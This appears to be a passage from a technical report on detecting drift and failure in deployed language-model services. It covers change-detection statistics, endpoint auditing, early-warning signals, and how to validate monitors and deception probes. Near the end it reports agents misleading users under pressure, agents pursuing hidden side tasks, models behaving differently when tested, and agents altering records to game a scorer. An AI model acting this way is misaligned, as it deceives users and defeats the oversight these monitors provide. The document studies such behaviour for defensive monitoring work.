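In this run, a plain limit of 10 units would have raised the alarm two steps earlier. CUSUM is more useful for smaller deviations that last. A level that stayed 8 units above its target would never cross the limit of 10, but S would grow by 3 at every step and exceed 20 on the seventh.

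In the run where Claude 3.5 Haiku slightly favoured the first total, CUSUM can also catch the slow imbalance that the rule about 90 per cent of the effort missed. The totals were level at step 12, so an engineer could start the sum there, using the difference between the two additions at each step as x. With k = 0.5 and h = 10, the alarm would go off at step 32, when the totals differed by 20. By step 100 they differed by 88.

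The same settings that caught the runaway level also produce a false alarm. In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 7 units to a level at step 15, and random changes then pushed it higher. From step 15 to step 18, the level was 9, 9, 12 and 15 units above target, so S reached at least 25 and the alarm went off. The alarm was false because the model had correctly added nothing to the level after step 15.

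Each level carries over to the next step, so a high reading is likely to be followed by another. The textbook formulas for CUSUM's false alarm rate assume independent readings, so they would predict too few false alarms here. An engineer should run the rule on complete logs from healthy runs and raise the alarm threshold h until false alarms are rare enough. Here, the engineer could also require that the agent is still adding to the level before the alarm goes off.

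### How many test questions are enough

With too few test questions, chance variation can hide a real decline. To compare success rates p₁ and p₂ from two versions, the number of independent answers needed from each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} .$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent false alarm rate, and the 0.84 to a power of 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Detecting a fall from 70 to 67 per cent takes about 3,760 answers per version, while detecting one from 70 to 60 per cent takes about 350.

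Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number. Questions that both versions answer correctly, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference between their success rates. If a share d of the questions has a different result under the new version, the number needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} .$$

When Chen and colleagues gave a medical exam to two versions of GPT-4, 12.2 per cent of the answers changed. If results on the bank's questions changed at the same rate, about 1,060 questions would be enough to detect a net fall of three percentage points. If the two versions' results were unrelated, d, the share of results that change, would be 43 per cent, and giving both versions the same questions would no longer reduce the number needed.

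Asking 100 questions ten times each gives a more precise result for those questions but adds no information about others, so it does not replace asking 1,000 different questions. A fixed set can also become unrepresentative as customers' needs change, so the bank should add new questions from time to time and run both the old and new sets for a while.

### Testing a rented model from outside

A provider serves a model to customers at an address called an endpoint. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the MMD to test whether an endpoint serves the model it is supposed to. They sample replies to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, and measure the similarity of two replies by counting the positions where they have the same character or token.

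The simulations compared models with versions of themselves that had either less precise weights (quantisation, which makes a model cheaper to run) or a statistical watermark in their text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker at telling a model with 16-bit weights from one with 32-bit weights.

In summer 2024, a study tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The result could depend on the task. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B endpoint passed a test on continuing Wikipedia paragraphs but failed on coding and general instructions, so customers will learn more by running the test on prompts like their own. A failed test is only a moderate guide to quality. On the coding task,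 the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far two sets of outputs differ, explained about 39 per cent of the variation in the accuracy gap between endpoints.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The outputs that one service sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from those of the official models on a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark. According to the paper, a pass doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled replies.

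Running such a test every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheaper method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send the single letter "x", request one token of output and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Rounding makes these values vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average each token's value over many requests and measure how far the averages move. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. On a benchmark of small changes that the researchers made to five models, their method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing.

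They then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. At each check they compared the last 24 readings with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Nobody knows how many were real. Two of the providers they asked did not reply, and two others declined to give details, although one said it makes changes regularly.

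Comparing adjacent days works for sudden changes but could miss a drift over several weeks, because both days' measurements shift together. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM (cumulative sum) as an alternative. A provider could also recognise the test prompt and answer it from an unchanged copy of the model. A more common obstacle is that only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

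Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the output text. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If the first token's score exceeds the second's by g, and no other token comes close, the model picks the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

at temperature T. In an exact tie, this is 50 per cent at any temperature. Suppose an update raises g from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability becomes 50.25 per cent, a change that would take hundreds of thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001 it becomes 99.995 per cent, so a few samples are enough. On a prompt with a clear favourite, the same update would have no visible effect at low temperature.

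The method finds near-ties by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Fewer than 1,500 requests were enough for most of the live services tested. Later checks cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that rely on text alone. A harmless change of hardware will also set off such a sensitive test, so a customer should treat an alarm as a reason to run a full set of quality tests.

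### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Even a large fall in a test score may not mean that a model has lost an ability. Chen and colleagues found that between GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions, its accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52 to 10 per cent. James Zou, a co-author, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

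In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that a model can have an ability without showing it in response to a particular prompt. They also pointed out that the first version of the study had asked only about prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". A model that gives the same answer to every question will get either full marks or none on a test that contains only primes, whatever its ability.

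In their revised study, Chen and colleagues measured the 84 per cent on equal numbers of primes and composites, so the March version did not answer "prime" every time. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, which excluded about 95 per cent of the composites in that range. A model that recognised easy composites, such as even numbers, and called everything else prime would produce both results.

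The June version classified almost 99 per cent of the numbers as composite. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it could have done by working through the steps.

The programming result shows the difference between behaviour and ability more clearly. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70 per cent of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52 per cent in March. The model had become better at writing these programs, but a company that ran its output automatically would have seen most of them fail. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such changes can break products even when the model keeps its ability.

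After an alarm, the bank can rescore the failed replies with the formatting removed, then retry the questions with a few different prompts. If the results recover, changing the prompt or the software that reads the replies may be enough. If they don't, the model may have lost the ability, although a prompt nobody has tried might still work. Customers get bad answers in either case, so the bank may want to return to the earlier version while it investigates, if the provider still offers it. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months.

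## Looking for warning signs before a sudden change

The alarms in the previous section go off after a measurement has changed. An earlier warning would need some sign of coming failure that appears while an assistant's answers are still good. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for similar signs in how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances.

### Critical slowing down

Some systems have a tipping point, a level of stress beyond which a small push starts a self-reinforcing change. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) write in *Anticipating critical transitions* that near many tipping points, a system recovers very slowly from small disturbances, an effect known as critical slowing down. Each disturbance lasts longer, so successive readings become more alike. New disturbances also arrive before the old ones have faded, so the readings vary more.

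The simplest model is

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi\, x_t + \text{noise},$$

where x is the distance from the normal state and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. The correlation between successive readings (the lag-1 autocorrelation) is then φ, the variance is 1/(1 − φ²) times that of the noise, and a disturbance shrinks by half in ln 0.5 / ln φ steps.

| φ | Variance, as a multiple of the noise | Half-life of a disturbance |
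|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 step |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 steps |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 13.5 steps |
| 0.99 | 50 | 69 steps |

Suppose the bank's assistant keeps notes on a long case, and routine checks correct half of the wrong entries before each new question. Then φ is 0.5. If the bank cuts back the checks and they correct only one wrong entry in twenty, φ rises to 0.95. If wrong entries also lead to new ones faster than the checks remove them, φ exceeds 1 and the errors multiply. The bank might see φ rising before then, while most answers are still right.

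Experiments on living systems have found this pattern. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012), fluctuations in laboratory yeast populations grew larger and lasted longer as the populations approached collapse. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers added predators to a lake over three years and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the first lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

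Other results are mixed. Scheffer and colleagues list positive findings for epilepsy, but a later study, *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019), contradicts them. Scheffer and colleagues' table also includes several climate and ecology studies in which the indicators gave no signal before a transition.

### What a language model service would need

Slowing down can warn of a tipping point only if the system approaches it gradually. A faulty software release replaces a healthy system in a single step. Until then, the old version recovers as quickly as ever, so its readings give no warning. The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints described earlier were of this kind.

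A model with frozen weights can approach a tipping point gradually only if something else changes slowly, such as the history of a long conversation or the notes an agent keeps. A model that continues training after release could also approach one gradually.

The disturbances must also be small. Scheffer and colleagues note that in very noisy systems a shock usually causes the transition long before the tipping point, so slowing down is unlikely to give a warning. A customer's abrupt change of subject could be such a shock. For noisy systems, they suggest looking for flickering, or brief switches to the other state. A chatbot, for example, might repeat a phrase for a turn or two and then recover.

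The last requirement is enough readings. With n readings, the standard error of an estimated φ is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n). When φ is 0.5, the standard error is 0.19 after 20 turns and 0.03 after 1,000. A short conversation therefore has too few readings to distinguish a φ of 0.5 from one of 0.7.

A busy service has thousands of conversations a day. Its operator could estimate φ from pairs of successive turns within each conversation, pooling the pairs from many conversations at the same stage. Joining the conversations into one series would not help, because an error in one customer's conversation does not carry over to the next customer's, so the series would contain no recovery to measure.

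The normal value of φ depends on the measurement. Across 202 conversations between people and language models, *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) found lag-1 autocorrelations from 0.057, for measures of how fast the embeddings move, to 0.928, for running totals. Smoothing also raises φ. A 20-reading moving average of unrelated readings has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.95, so smoothed data can look like a system close to collapse. Even a real rise may have another cause, which is why Scheffer and colleagues describe slowing down as a broad sign of possible change that needs further diagnosis.

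### Johnson and Huo's formula

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) try to calculate from a model's activations when its output will change from good to bad, rather than measuring variance or autocorrelation. They extend a formula for a single attention head from their earlier paper, *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). An attention head is a component of a language model that mixes information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to some than to others.

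For the prompt "Is the Earth flat?", good output says that the Earth is round and bad output says that it is flat. Johnson and Huo average the activation vectors of six example phrases of each kind to get a vector B for good output and D for bad output. The prompt has its own vector, A. After n good statements, the simplified attention head gives the prompt a weight proportional to e^(A·B) and each good statement a weight proportional to e^(B·B). The next output is bad if the weighted average of these vectors has a larger dot product with D than with B. That happens once n passes

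$$n^* = \frac{(A\cdot B - A\cdot D)\,e^{A\cdot B}}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B}} ,$$

leaving out a scaling constant in the exponents. If the prompt's dot product with D is larger than with B, the output is bad from the start and n* is 0. Otherwise, good output can tip later only if B·D is larger than B·B. This is impossible if B and D have the same length, so a forecast of delayed tipping requires the bad phrases to have the longer average vector. That difference in length may have little to do with what the phrases mean.

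Earlier parts of a conversation add terms to the numerator. In Johnson and Huo's two-dimensional example, n* is 1 when the content points towards D and 4 when it points the opposite way.

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters, including GPT-2. They used three contested prompts per model, which gave 18 cases. The formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 16 of them, while always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13. They report a very small p-value, but it is based on comparing the formula with a coin toss. A guesser who is right 72 per cent of the time, the same rate as always predicting immediate tipping, would get at least 16 out of 18 about 9 per cent of the time.

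The procedure also only partly tests forecasting. It lets the model write one token, then predicts immediate tipping if the text already favours D. It records tipping at the first step where the text's dot product with D is at least as large as its dot product with B. For immediate tipping, the forecast and the outcome are therefore almost the same measurement, and the forecast comes too late to prevent the bad output.

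In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) added a 12-billion-parameter model and reported 19 correct cases out of 21. They used the same three prompts, so the larger model added only three cases. In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) gave the same figure and acknowledged caveats about unequal classes, the choice of phrases and dependence between cases.

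The follow-up also claims that a corpus of 207,443 chatbot replies confirmed a prediction published eleven months earlier. The replies came from the conversations of 19 people whom chatbots had harmed. The share of earlier content that was bad best predicted whether the next turn would be bad, while the length of the conversation made almost no difference. Johnson and Huo say this rules out the possibility that the topic simply persisted, but a user who keeps returning to a delusion could produce the same pattern. They did not calculate n* for these conversations, so the corpus cannot show whether the formula predicts when a chatbot will tip.

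A stronger test would fix the phrases in advance, use hundreds of new prompts, and score only outputs that start well. The forecasts would also have to beat a classifier that uses only the prompt.

### The argument that no warning is possible

Truong and Truong argue that slowing down cannot warn of collapse in a large class of systems that learn from their own output. Their model tracks the probabilities of N possible outputs:

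$$P_{t+1}(s) = (1-\beta)\,\frac{P_t(s)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{s'} P_t(s')^{\alpha}} + \frac{\beta}{N} .$$

If α is above 1, common outputs become more common. The second term adds a share β of fresh material spread evenly over all outputs. Equal probabilities are stable if α is below 1/(1 − β). Above this threshold, one output takes over. With 50 outputs and β = 0.003, the entropy drops from 3.91 to 1.18 at the threshold. Truong and Truong argue that because this drop is discontinuous, autocorrelation and variance stay finite up to the threshold and provide no early warning.

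The paper's first theorem contradicts this, because it shows that a small deviation from equal probabilities is multiplied by (1 − β)α at each step. This factor is φ in the simple model above and equals α divided by the threshold, so it is 0.95 when α is at 95 per cent of the threshold and 1 at the threshold. If small random disturbances kept moving the probabilities, the autocorrelation and variance of the probabilities would therefore rise as in the table.

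There would still be a warning before a sudden early jump. When α is 1, the first term leaves the ratios between the probabilities unchanged and the fresh material pulls them towards equality, so no collapsed state exists yet. With β = 0.003, φ has already reached 0.997 at that point, and a disturbance takes about 231 steps to shrink by half.

The ecological literature doesn't support the argument either. Truong and Truong say that slowing down applies to continuous transitions, and give the fold bifurcation as an example. At a fold, however, the current stable state disappears and the system jumps to another one. Scheffer and colleagues call the fold a classic case of slowing down. In the yeast study, which Truong and Truong also cite, slowing down preceded a population collapse. For their claim that jumps have no such signs, they cite a 2008 paper in which Guttal and Jayaprakash call changing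 skewness "an early warning signal" in the title.

There is a better reason to expect no warning when language models train on their own text. In Truong and Truong's model, α is 1 divided by the sampling temperature. They apply the model to earlier experiments with temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9 and β from 0.05 to 0.10. These settings put α at or above the threshold from the first generation, so there is no gradual approach during which recovery could slow down. The language models in those experiments also lost their diversity within five to nine generations, which gives too few readings to estimate φ.

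### Attempts to measure warning time

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) is the closest test on long conversations. Three models each tracked details such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses through 30 conversations of 100 turns, and each turn had an exact answer. When the models had only the full conversation to work from, their accuracy fell from about 60 per cent to about 10 per cent after turn 20. When a program instead gave them a correct summary of the current state, accuracy stayed between 65 and 71 per cent from turn 21 onwards.

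None of the quality measures gave a reliable warning across models. In GPT-4o mini, the similarity between repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy collapsed, perhaps because the model was reasoning consistently from a wrong balance. The decline also began at the first turn, which left no period of normal performance to use as a baseline. Şenol did not measure autocorrelation or recovery time, so the result does not rule out critical slowing down in such conversations.

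At least one kind of failure, the repetition loop, can be predicted before it starts in some models. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of three open-weight models to predict these loops. They set each threshold so that at most 5 per cent of healthy validation responses would raise an alarm. For two models, the first alarm usually came before the loop, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, that is about three to five seconds, which is enough for a program to stop the response but not for a person to step in. For the third model, Mistral, the first alarm usually came after the loop had started.

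De Negri and colleagues also tested six simple rules based on length, repeated text or the model's confidence. None warned much more often than alarms placed at random. A rule that only checked whether the response had reached its maximum length had a nearly perfect AUC, but it could never give a warning because by then the loop had already run to the end.

For agents, activations may also give earlier warning of failure than text does. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that activations predicted failed runs before behaviour could predict them about as well. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) found that the visible signs of failure in dialogues and agent runs were few and tended to come late.

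*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) gives more reason for optimism about text. It reports that a statistical model of how far a conversation's meaning moves between turns could warn of most failures several turns ahead, with a modest rate of false alerts. But the failures tended to follow abrupt changes of subject, and slowing down is least likely to precede a failure with a sudden external cause.

None of these studies measured useful warning time on a deployed model. The Collapse Index's short lead over IsoScore came from training runs too.

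### An experiment that would show it

The bank could begin with copies of its assistant that keep notes on fictional accounts, where a program knows every correct balance. At first, checks would correct half of the wrong entries between questions. The copies would then go into four groups:

| Group | Change over 1,000 questions | Result if the warning works |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Checks become rarer until the assistant fails | Alarm before the failure |
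| Partial | Checks become rarer but stop short of causing failure | Few alarms |
| Constant | No change | Few alarms |
| Sudden | Checks stop at a random moment | No more alarms before that moment than in the constant group |

The partial group matters because less frequent checks slow recovery even when no collapse follows. If the alarm goes off as often in this group as in the gradual group, it detects slower recovery but does not predict failure.

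Every 25 questions, the experimenters would add one wrong entry and count how many questions passed before it was gone. This is a version of the disturb-and-return test for loops. They would define failure in advance, for example as fewer than half of the last 20 answers being correct, and set the alarm threshold using separate healthy runs. They would then compare the alarm with random alarms and with CUSUM applied to the share of correct answers. If CUSUM raised an alarm just as early, measuring recovery would be unnecessary.

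The number of healthy runs limits how precisely the experiment can estimate the false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in 12 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 22 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Bringing that upper bound below 5 per cent would take 59 healthy runs with no false alarms.

If the alarm passed, the bank could run it silently on live cases with the same threshold, while staff checked a random sample of answers to find out when each failure began. A warning would be useful if it usually came early enough for the planned response. If staff need ten minutes to take over a case, for example, an alarm five seconds before the first wrong answer is too late.

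## Testing whether a monitor works

The bank can test an alarm by causing failures in a copy of its assistant, at moments it chooses, and counting how many set off the alarm. This is better than waiting for the assistant to fail, because failures may be rare and nobody may notice the ones the alarm misses.

### Building the test

Suppose an alarm is meant to go off when the assistant loses track of a customer's account. To test it, engineers run 400 simulated conversations. In half of them, they change a balance in the assistant's notes at a random turn and record that turn as the onset. They leave the other half unchanged as controls. The turn has to be random because if every fault came at turn 10, an alarm that always went off at turn 10 would seem to detect every fault on time.

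The faults should also vary in size. Chauvin and colleagues varied them when testing their log-probability method. They made 58 altered versions of each of five models by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding noise, in amounts that rose by powers of two. They also compared each unchanged model with itself 1,000 times to see what scores occur when nothing has changed. Because they knew the size of every change, they could find the smallest one each method detected with an AUC of 0.9. Their method detected the removal of about 0.1 per cent of the weights, while model equality testing detected a removal only when it reached half of them.

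Engineers should check that each injected fault took effect. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents mislead users about their work under pressure, for example after a notice that claims authority. When they scheduled the notice for turn 15, only 9 of 24 Gemini 3.8 Flash runs received it, because the model had often finished by then. The judge labelled six of the 24 runs deceptive, but four of those six had never received the notice, so it would have been wrong to attribute all six to it.

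Some of the healthy controls should look like failures. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested detectors for requests for help with cyberattacks. Their controls included harmless questions about past attacks, and conversations that seemed to lead towards an attack but never did. The bank could include conversations in which customers correct their own earlier statements, so that the assistant has a good reason to change its notes.

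The engineers then divide the conversations into a tuning set and a test set. They should put all the turns of a conversation in the same set, since those turns resemble each other. They choose the threshold using the tuning set and don't change it afterwards. The test set should include kinds of failure that the tuning set lacks. If the tuning set has only altered balances, the test set could also have missing transactions and notes about the wrong customer. Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors on very long inputs and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training), neither of which they had used to choose the threshold.

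The results should give misses, false alarms and delay separately for each kind of failure. An alarm before the failure begins counts as a false alarm. A missed failure has no delay, so a monitor that catches only the most obvious failures can have a short average delay. Reporting the share of all failures caught within a deadline, such as five turns, avoids this problem.

The onset of some failures is harder to define. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gave some agents a hidden side task from the start, but the agents usually began with ordinary work. The paper therefore placed the onset at the first action that served the side task and treated everything before it as healthy.

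Engineers need about 3,000 independent checks of healthy models, with no alarms, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the false alarm rate is below one in 1,000.

### CKA, Procrustes distance and Shesha

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) tested three measures of how much a model's representations have changed. All three use two tables of vectors, X and Y, which come from running the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model. Each table has one row per prompt.

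Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between prompts. After subtracting the average row from each table, it computes the dot product of every pair of rows. If K and L are the resulting tables for the two versions, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}} .$$

CKA is 1 if the two tables are the same apart from scale. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so it does not affect CKA.

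Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of vectors until it fits the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining difference:

$$\min_R \lVert XR - Y\rVert .$$

Shesha is Raju's own measure, and the name covers two different calculations. The original, from Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, looks at a single model. It splits the activations at random into two halves, computes the distance between every pair of prompts from each half, and takes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The final score is an average over 30 splits. The drift experiments in *The Geometric Canary* instead compare the full distances in the old and new versions:

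$$\text{drift} = 1 - \text{rank correlation}(D_\text{old}, D_\text{new}) .$$

Raju attributes Shesha's sensitivity to the fact that rotations can change it. This explanation doesn't apply to the drift score, which uses full cosine distances. As Raju points out in *Geometric Stability*, rotations don't change those distances, though they can change the split-half version of Shesha.

In the earlier example, four directions had variance shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. If an update deletes one of the three small directions, CKA falls only to 0.99995, while a common form of Procrustes similarity falls to 0.995, a drop almost 100 times as large. Neither drop would trigger an alarm set at 5 per cent, even if the lost direction separated stolen cards from declined ones.

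Shesha's drift score can also miss that loss because it uses only the order of the distances. Suppose the distance between "stolen" and "declined" is 0.3, and their distances from "mortgage" are 0.5 and 0.6. If the first distance shrinks to 0.05 and the others stay the same, the order is unchanged and the drift is zero.

### What the four Canary experiments found

In the first experiment, Raju compared 23 pairs of models, nearly all consisting of a base model and the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. The models had from 140 million to 7 billion parameters. Average drift was 25.1 per cent on Shesha and 12.9 per cent on CKA. Raju concludes that Shesha detects nearly twice as much change, but the two scores have different scales, so the larger number does not prove that Shesha is more sensitive.

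In the second experiment, Raju altered 16 language models by adding noise to them, reducing their numerical precision, or adding small matrices to their weights, as in the fine-tuning method LoRA. He writes that all the measures rose steadily with the size of the change, but in his LoRA table all three were lower at rank 8 than at rank 4 (the rank sets how many independent directions a matrix can change). The text and a table also give different figures for Shesha drift at 8-bit precision, 0.74 per cent in one and 2.1 per cent in the other.

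The third experiment measured accuracy as well as drift. Raju added noise at 51 levels to 26 embedding models and tested how well a simple classifier could still tell positive from negative sentences. All three measures tracked the loss of accuracy about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.927 for Shesha, 0.935 for Procrustes and 0.937 for CKA. Shesha reached the alarm threshold of 5 per cent drift at a lower noise level than CKA in 19 models and at the same level in the other seven.

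Raju's averages, all in per cent except the noise level, suggest that much of this lead comes from using one threshold for every measure:

| Noise level | Accuracy lost | Shesha drift | CKA drift | Procrustes drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 15.4 |
| 0.15 | 1.4 | 11.5 | 9.0 | 23.2 |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 32.9 | 27.1 | 39.4 |
| 0.50 | 22.5 | 81.3 | 77.2 | 71.6 |

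If the alarm thresholds were 5.4 per cent for Shesha, 3.9 for CKA and 15.4 for Procrustes, all three averages would reach them at the same noise level. The "earlier warning" means an alarm at a lower noise level. Nothing in the experiment changed over time, so it could not measure detection delay.

The fourth experiment repeated the test on 15 language models and also measured false alarms. The correlations with accuracy loss were between 0.903 and 0.915. Raju counted an alarm as false if accuracy had fallen by less than 1 per cent. Procrustes raised an alarm in 44 per cent of these cases, compared with 7.3 per cent for Shesha and CKA. On the LoRA changes alone, the rates were 38.7 per cent for Procrustes and 6.5 per cent for Shesha.

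These rates also depend on the threshold, whereas the AUC does not. The three measures separated harmful from harmless LoRA changes about equally well, with AUCs of 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. If each threshold allowed 5 per cent false alarms, Shesha would catch 90.2 per cent of the harmful changes and Procrustes 85.4 per cent. This gap is the best evidence in Shesha's favour, but it is small and comes from one benchmark.

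The high correlations with accuracy are weaker evidence than they seem. More noise increases drift and reduces accuracy, so any quantity that grows with noise would correlate with the damage. A harder test would mix harmful updates with beneficial ones, because both can cause similar drift. In the first experiment, all 23 pairs had a Shesha drift above 10 per cent, so an alarm set at 5 per cent would have gone off for every developer's instruction training, which is usually an improvement. A noisy embedding model with about the same drift as the average pair had lost several points of accuracy.

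Raju, the study's only author, also tested his own measure, and the models he used are small by current standards. He has published the code, so another team could repeat the comparison on real updates with a separate threshold for each measure.

### Many checks and rare failures

At a false alarm rate of 7.3 per cent, 30 independent checks on a healthy system have about a 90 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm (1 − 0.927³⁰), unless the bank uses one of the sequential tests described earlier. This calculation fits checks on new samples of live conversations better than daily checks of a frozen model on fixed prompts, which are not independent. The frozen model produces almost the same activations each day, so after a harmless update the alarm would probably go off every day or never.

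In the earlier example of stuck runs, about one alarm in seven was true. That share falls further when failures are rarer. Let π be the share of conversations that fail, r the share of failures that the monitor catches, and f the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are right, called the precision, is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} .$$

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 fails, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of failures with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Out of a million conversations, 100 fail and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 healthy ones, so only about 0.9 per cent of its alarms are correct. Catching all 100 failures would raise that share to only about 1 per cent. If the monitor still caught 90, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half its alarms to be correct.

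A test can easily hide this problem. If half the conversations in a test set are failures, 98.9 per cent of the same monitor's alarms are correct. Engineers should therefore calculate precision using the failure rate they expect in service.

A second check can raise precision. If it confirms 90 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, 81 true and about 100 false alarms remain, so precision is 45 per cent. But if the same features cause errors in both checks and the second confirms 20 per cent of the false alarms, precision is only about 4 per cent.

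A monitor with a high AUC can still miss most false claims at the low false alarm rates that a service needs. In AgentDecept, Zhang and colleagues trained activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect false claims in agents' reports. One probe had an AUC of 0.979, but with its threshold set to flag 1 per cent of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 runs with false claims. It caught 21 at 2 per cent and all 37 at 5 per cent.

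The benchmark's runs lasted 16 turns on average. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 5 per cent per turn would flag about 56 per cent of healthy runs at least once, and a rate of 1 per cent would flag about 15 per cent. The real shares are probably lower because neighbouring turns are alike. Still, an operator whose staff will respond to runs needs to measure the false alarm rate per run.

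### Artificial failures and unreliable labels

A monitor can pass a test by detecting how engineers induced the failures rather than the failures themselves. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models to distinguish honest answers from answers given under instructions to lie. The probes did so with an AUC of at least 0.998. But the models may have answered correctly in 29 to 41 per cent of the cases where they were told to lie, and the probes separated these answers from honest ones as well as they separated the successful lies. The probes may therefore have detected the instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies without being asked.

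The bank can test whether the alarm detects the wrong balance or only the edit that inserted it. In some healthy conversations, the engineers would use the same software to replace a balance with an identical one. If this sham fault sets off the alarm, the alarm is detecting the edit.

Wrong labels can also make a monitor look worse than it is. Suppose a judge model labels 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are failures. If it labels all 100 correctly but also marks 1 per cent of the healthy conversations as failures, its labels will include 99 false failures. A monitor that flagged only the 100 real failures would then appear to miss about half of the labelled failures.

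Judges can also fail to reach a verdict. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash vote three times on each run, and excluded undecided runs from their deception rates. For GPT-6 Astra, 7 of the 405 decided runs were judged deceptive, a rate of 1.7 per cent. Another 72 runs had no firm verdict, so the rate over all 477 runs could be anywhere from 1.5 to 16.6 per cent, depending on how many of those 72 were deceptive. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also one of the models under test, and it wrote some of the artificial dialogues used to train the probes. A blind spot in that model could therefore affect the labels, the training data and the results.

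Using a second model to check the first model's labels is useful, but both may make the same mistakes. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated that 0.74 per cent of the labels in their training data were wrong, using Claude Fable 5's verdicts as the standard. A bank that uses a model as a judge should have staff label a random sample of cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. Checking only the cases where two models disagree would miss the errors they share.

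### Models that react to the test or the monitor

A model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents tried to alter their records because of what they expected the scorer to check. If the bank's assistant were more careful in tests, its healthy test conversations would not represent normal service. A threshold based on them could cause too many false alarms after release, and the test would miss failures that occur only outside tests.

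Engineers can look for such differences by training a classifier to separate test conversations from live ones. If the classifier relies on obvious clues, such as round account balances or customers who never make typing errors, the model could use them too. The engineers can then remove these clues and repeat the comparison. They should also run the monitor silently on live conversations, as proposed for the early-warning alarm.

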